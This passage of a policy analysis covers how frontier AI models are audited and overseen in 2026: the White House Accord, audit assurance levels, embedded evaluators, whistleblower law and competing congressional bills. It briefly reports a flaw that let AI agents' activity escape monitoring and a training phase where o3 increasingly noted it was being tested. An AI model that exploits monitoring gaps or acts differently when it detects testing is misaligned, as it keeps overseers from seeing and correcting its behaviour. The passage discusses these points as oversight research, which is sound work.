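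In August the leading companies agreed to a framework for these reviews, but the administration doesn't plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). The public can't see which models it covers. In September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to release the framework, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Officials have good reason to keep a test of weapons knowledge secret, but that reason hardly applies to the rule for which models they test. Without seeing that rule, outsiders can't tell whether an untested model was exempt or its developer refused testing.

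### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that track a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems
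- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The White House AI safety accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and wants the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices.

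A federal task force oversees the accord. In October it told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it agreed dates with them, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
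| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But none of these commitments specifies who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, what standard to apply, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

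The auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. But according to the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who helps run the monitoring would later have to judge their own work.

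The timing is also tight. If a company hires its auditor on December 31 and its board committee meets on January 31, the auditor has a month to work. That might be enough time to review some documents and run some tests, but not to learn how a large company makes its decisions.

A company that misses these dates breaks no law, but if it publicly and falsely claims to have met them, it could face a deception claim like the one California is bringing against OpenAI.

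### How sure can an auditor be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At each higher level, auditors have more access and more time, and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
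| 2, moderate | Months; extensive records, staff interviews, the model with safeguards removed | Careless testing; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, training data and decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
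| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on the chips themselves | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks of tests, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for release. System cards don't offer this confirmation, so readers currently have to take the company's word for both its test results and its compliance with those rules.

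The paper recommends level one for all frontier AI and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at level one. It predicted that level two would be practical by mid-2026, but that levels three and four needed heavy investment and might not be ready until 2027. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do the audits, so they have an interest in the proposal.

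Cost isn't much of an obstacle for the largest developers, since a second-level audit costs about as much as California's maximum fine for one violation.

More seriously, people may mistake the levels for safety ratings. A level-three auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. Financial auditing has long had a similar problem, because the public tends to assume that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less.

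### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes placing evaluators in a developer's offices with the same access as the employees who assess the same risks. If the company refuses a request for information, it should explain why.

One of the flaws METR found during its three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 caused the company's systems to mislabel some of its AI agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. Anthropic hadn't known about the flaw, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing only the model could have worked for months without finding it, because the fault was in the systems around the model.

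Under the paper's proposal, evaluators would examine at least three things: how a company monitors its internal agents, what stops those agents from doing damage, and whether its models are aligned. To check alignment, evaluators would test snapshots saved during training, because a problem can appear partway through and no longer be visible by the end. During one phase of training OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators would also ask the company's researchers whether they expect their methods to keep working for the next three, six and twelve months.

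Under this design, assessment is continuous, and evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer can remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Serious problems that staff don't fix go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has promised to do so on an ongoing basis. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support.

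Embedded evaluators would learn a lot about a few subjects, while auditors at the higher assurance levels would examine the whole company, including its records of decisions and computing use. Embedded evaluation could start sooner, since two companies have already tried versions of it, but it would leave more of the company unexamined.

### Problems that both proposals face

Auditors lose independence if they can't afford to lose a client. Some professional rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. If an audit firm served only the accord's six signatories and charged them equally, each would provide about 17%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may have too few companies for the usual limits, and they want progress by the end of 2026 toward payment methods that don't depend on the audited company. Under the accord,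 however, each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

Working for free makes an evaluator only partly independent of the developer. METR took no payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get invited back. Evaluators who spend a long time embedded in a company could also grow sympathetic to its staff.

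Contracts can limit what evaluators find. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the model involved in the attack or look directly at data from the company's infrastructure. AEF-1, a standard from a forum of AI evaluators, calls for evaluators to disclose their identity, access, financial ties and any limits on publication. These disclosures would let readers see how limited an investigation was, though they wouldn't broaden it.

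Companies worry that evaluators will leak secrets. Banks, nuclear plants and government facilities handle the same worry with supervised rooms, company laptops and waiting periods before an inspector can take a job in the industry. With a strict waiting period, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. OpenAI, which is defending lawsuits by several states, has reason to fear a detailed record of its faults. The paper on embedded assessments suggests ways to limit the disclosure of sensitive material, but says companies will mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that can't reveal anything embarrassing is of little use.

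There is also a shortage of people to do this checking. METR's pilot took one person three weeks and covered only part of one company's monitoring. Repeating it every quarter at all six signatories would take 72 weeks of work a year, which two people could manage. Covering everything in the proposal would take far more work, and it requires people as skilled as a developer's own senior researchers. Investigators at OpenAI had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

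Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to help with audits, and accrediting auditors so that quality doesn't fall as the field grows. They also warn that small audit organisations may decline to audit the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits they couldn't afford to lose.

### Employees who speak up

Employees already have the access that evaluators must negotiate for, so they may be the first to know that a test went wrong. California's SB 53 protects those whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish or silence them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

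Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Protection under SB 53 depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists or private evaluators, so an engineer who gave the same document to CAISI and to METR could have the law's protection for the first disclosure but not the second.

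The EU's Code of Practice is less firm. It calls on signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and one sign of this, according to the Code, is that they don't retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The AI Act itself goes further by extending the legal protections of the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. In the United States, a draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes whistleblower protections, but Congress has not passed it.

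On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

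Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can assign someone to talk to an evaluator and still forbid that person to share certain files. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said, and whether OpenAI had enforced it against others, none of which is public. If the dispute is about what the researchers told METR, SB 53 may not help them much unless they had also raised their concerns with a manager or an authority listed in the law.

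The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could weaken outside checks even if the company was right about its policies. Embedded evaluators rely on interviews to learn what the documents leave out, and an employee who isn't sure which answers are allowed will probably give short ones. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing with its evaluators, before they arrive, on a written list of what staff may tell them, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

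## Who should decide how much testing is enough?

Bills before Congress propose four answers. A developer could decide for itself and disclose what it did. The government could write standards that every developer must meet. A developer could owe a general duty of care and have to prove on request that it was taking reasonable precautions. Or government experts could examine each model before its release. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but none of the proposals below had become law by early December.

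### Developers decide and disclose

Supporters of letting companies decide argue that nobody else knows enough. The people who trained a model know what data it saw and which tests have become too easy for it, and they can write a new test in a week. A federal agency has to propose a rule, invite comments and publish a final version, and newer models may have made the rule obsolete by then. A bad rule also makes every company repeat the same mistake. If companies choose their own tests and publish the results, one company can catch a problem that another missed, and customers can avoid the company that tests least.

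SB 53 mostly follows this approach. On September 24, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, proposed a federal transparency bill. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

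Disclosure works only if readers can tell a good test from a bad one, and the gaps in system cards often make that impossible.

### The government sets binding standards

On September 16, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, posted by ARI (2026), an advocacy group that signed it, they argue that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on the safety of their products. They cite the summer's incidents and companies' incomplete disclosure of them. They want mandatory government standards and mandatory independent audits. Common standards would also help a careful company, which now risks losing customers to a competitor that tests less and releases sooner.

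The letter doesn't describe what the standards would contain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, is much more detailed. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for them. Auditors would check every year whether each large developer had followed its framework.

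The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for internal use. To get a licence, a verifier would submit its own proposed tests and methods for approval, so neither Congress nor the developer would choose them. It would lose the licence if those methods became obsolete.

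The bill's definition of "adequate" is less demanding than it sounds. It requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects $100 billion in benefits from a model and sees a 5% chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Most people would want a stricter limit on risk, especially since those who benefit from the model may not be those it harms.

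### A duty of care, with proof on request

Supporters of a duty of care want a standard that keeps up with the technology without Congress having to amend the law. Reasonable precautions in 2027 may include a test that nobody had invented in 2026. Companies could choose their methods but would have to defend them to someone outside the company.

Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar worked on such a bill in September. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants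 to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

Negligence law already requires reasonable care, but someone usually has to suffer harm before a court examines what the company did. Under the Senate proposal, an official could do so before anything went wrong. But a company might not know whether its testing was adequate until the official had judged it.

The proposal's scope may also be narrow. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. A bill limited to those risks wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

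Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under that bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the Senate proposal, the government could block the model, and the company would have to go to court to challenge the decision. This difference could matter more than how either bill defines risk, because evidence about a new model is usually unclear, and whoever has to go to court with unclear evidence is likely to lose.

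### The government examines each model

The case for federal testing is that a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably. Government testers don't lose sales if they report a problem, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

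The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that minimum is less than 1% of daily revenue, though the bill sets no maximum.

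Despite its strict penalties, the bill doesn't require a model to pass testing. The department would give the company a report on the risks it found, and the company could then release the model. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The bill would therefore mainly gather evidence for a future approval system.

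Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* in July. It would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could test what the model might do to their systems. The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the company would not have to follow. Another Democratic bill would have given federal reviewers access 45 days before release, but Cruz blocked it.

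| Proposal | Who would judge the testing | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Britt's disclosure bill | Mainly the developer and its readers | Senators announced it on September 24, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, auditors and licensed verifiers | Members introduced it on July 23, 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | The government, with appeal to a federal court | Talks stalled in late September |
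| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators without a licence; a court, in an emergency | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it in October |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy, without a passing score | Its sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026 |
| Warner's bill | NSA, which would give voluntary guidance | Warner introduced it in July 2026 |
| Democratic bill with 45-day access | Federal reviewers | Cruz blocked it |

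### Are test methods ready for binding rules?

Tests for frontier models go out of date quickly. If a law passed in March 2025 had required testing models on hour-long software tasks, those tests would reveal almost nothing about today's models. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests or scores into a statute, and neither Hawley and Blumenthal's bill nor Warner's does so.

This argument is weaker against binding rules in general, because some requirements stay useful when the tests change, such as testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or trying as hard as a realistic attacker would. The EU's Code of Practice already includes both.

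A legislature can demand good evidence without designing the studies, as Congress did for drugs in 1962. It required drug makers to show "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but didn't list the trials in the statute. Companies run and pay for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results are good enough.

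Companies often discuss the design of a major trial with the FDA beforehand, including what result would count as success. AI developers could copy this now. Anthropic, for example, could have agreed in advance with an outside body on what biology results would put Mythos 5.2 over its threshold.

When an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules didn't anticipate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can write special conditions for that design. An AI regulator could do the same for a model with an unusual ability, while keeping its general rules.

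The comparison with aviation fails because AI developers can't calculate risk the way aircraft engineers do. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would cause a catastrophe on an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flying would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, for 95% confidence, even with no failures. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and the backups for each one. An AI developer has no comparable list of parts from which to calculate the chance that a model will attack someone.

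The comparison with drugs fails because the timing differs. A drug remains the same molecule through years of trials, while AI developers replace their models within weeks. An unreleased model can also do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, whereas an unapproved drug in a storeroom harms nobody.

AI tests are immature, which is a good reason to keep rules flexible. It doesn't justify leaving the final judgement to the developer, because the harder the evidence is to interpret, the more it matters that the person interpreting it doesn't profit from a release.

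### Can the government hire the experts?

Government testers have already found problems that companies missed, such as the security flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. But a programme that examined every frontier model would need far more people. If six companies each released a major model every 43 days, Anthropic's average in 2026, a new one would arrive about once a week. If each review took 45 days, the programme would be examining about six models at any time. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, enough for six per model if they did nothing else.

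Expertise also doesn't guarantee consistent decisions. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators criticised the Trump administration for overseeing new models unpredictably and using unclear standards to judge their risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators belong to the opposing party, but their complaint supports a real objection to government approval. If officials can block a model without a published standard, they can favour one company or punish another.

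The FRONTIER Act would reduce the number of experts the government needs by relying on private verifiers, but the Commerce Department would still need people who could judge whether a verifier's methods were good. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one with room for new clients. If the department never issued a licence, whether for lack of staff or lack of interest, they would never have to hire one.

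Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies heavily on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. The FAA had binding standards and decades of experience, but it didn't know enough about the aircraft's new flight-control software. An AI regulator would have the same problem and start with less experience.

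### What does delay cost?

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to Solender. President Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax and said China would not hold back its own AI.

A 45-day wait would be slightly longer than the average gap between Anthropic's major releases, so the company could have its next model ready before the public got the last one. If reviews could overlap, the company could still release as many models each year, but each would arrive about six weeks later. If a new model raised revenue by 1% at a company earning $50 billion a year, that delay would cost about $62 million. The cost would be lower if the review ran alongside the company's own tests.

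Users would also lose from the delay. A hospital might have to wait six weeks for a model that is better at finding flaws in its software, while criminals could keep using the tools they already had. Warner's bill would partly address this by giving some defenders early access.

The wait could also put the models a company uses further ahead of the ones outsiders can examine. The ban in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers only release outside the company, so a developer could spend the waiting period using the new model to build its successor. That may be riskier than selling the new model. A waiting period makes more sense if it also restricts high-risk internal use.

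The length of the wait should depend on how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that the public has downloaded. Waiting six weeks to examine a very capable model before its weights become public seems reasonable, but the same wait is harder to justify for a minor update to a chatbot.

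### Should a federal law override state laws?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, or override them with a federal one. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some of them, but the company said that wording was "not precise enough". The organisations behind the September letter want a federal minimum that states can exceed.

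Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies sell the same model in every state, and that fifty sets of rules would waste effort that could go into testing. In their summary of the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors promise uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A federal agency can also use classified information that a state office may never see.

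So far, though, the state laws are similar enough that a company can write one framework for California, New York and Illinois. The case for a single rule would be much stronger if two states required incompatible tests.

A federal law could also be stricter than California's on some points and weaker on others, as the FRONTIER Act shows:

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
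| Quality of testing | A licensed verifier judges it at the largest developers | No outside judge |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Report within 72 hours | No report required |
| False statements | Bans knowingly false statements in reports on new models | Bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately | $1 million per violation |

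Replacing SB 53 with the FRONTIER Act would probably improve testing at the largest companies, but it could make it easier for them to mislead the public outside those reports. A federal minimum would avoid that trade-off. The bill would still let state attorneys general choose to receive incident reports and sue companies that break the federal transparency rules.

Pre-emption could matter most for laws that don't mention AI, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI. A broad pre-emption clause might block some such suits, while a narrow one would affect only statutes like SB 53. If Congress created a federal duty of care that only the government could enforce and blocked state negligence claims, people harmed by a badly tested model could have fewer rights than they do now.

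The Senate talks stalled in late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Democrats then won control of both chambers, starting in January. According to Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A new bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.
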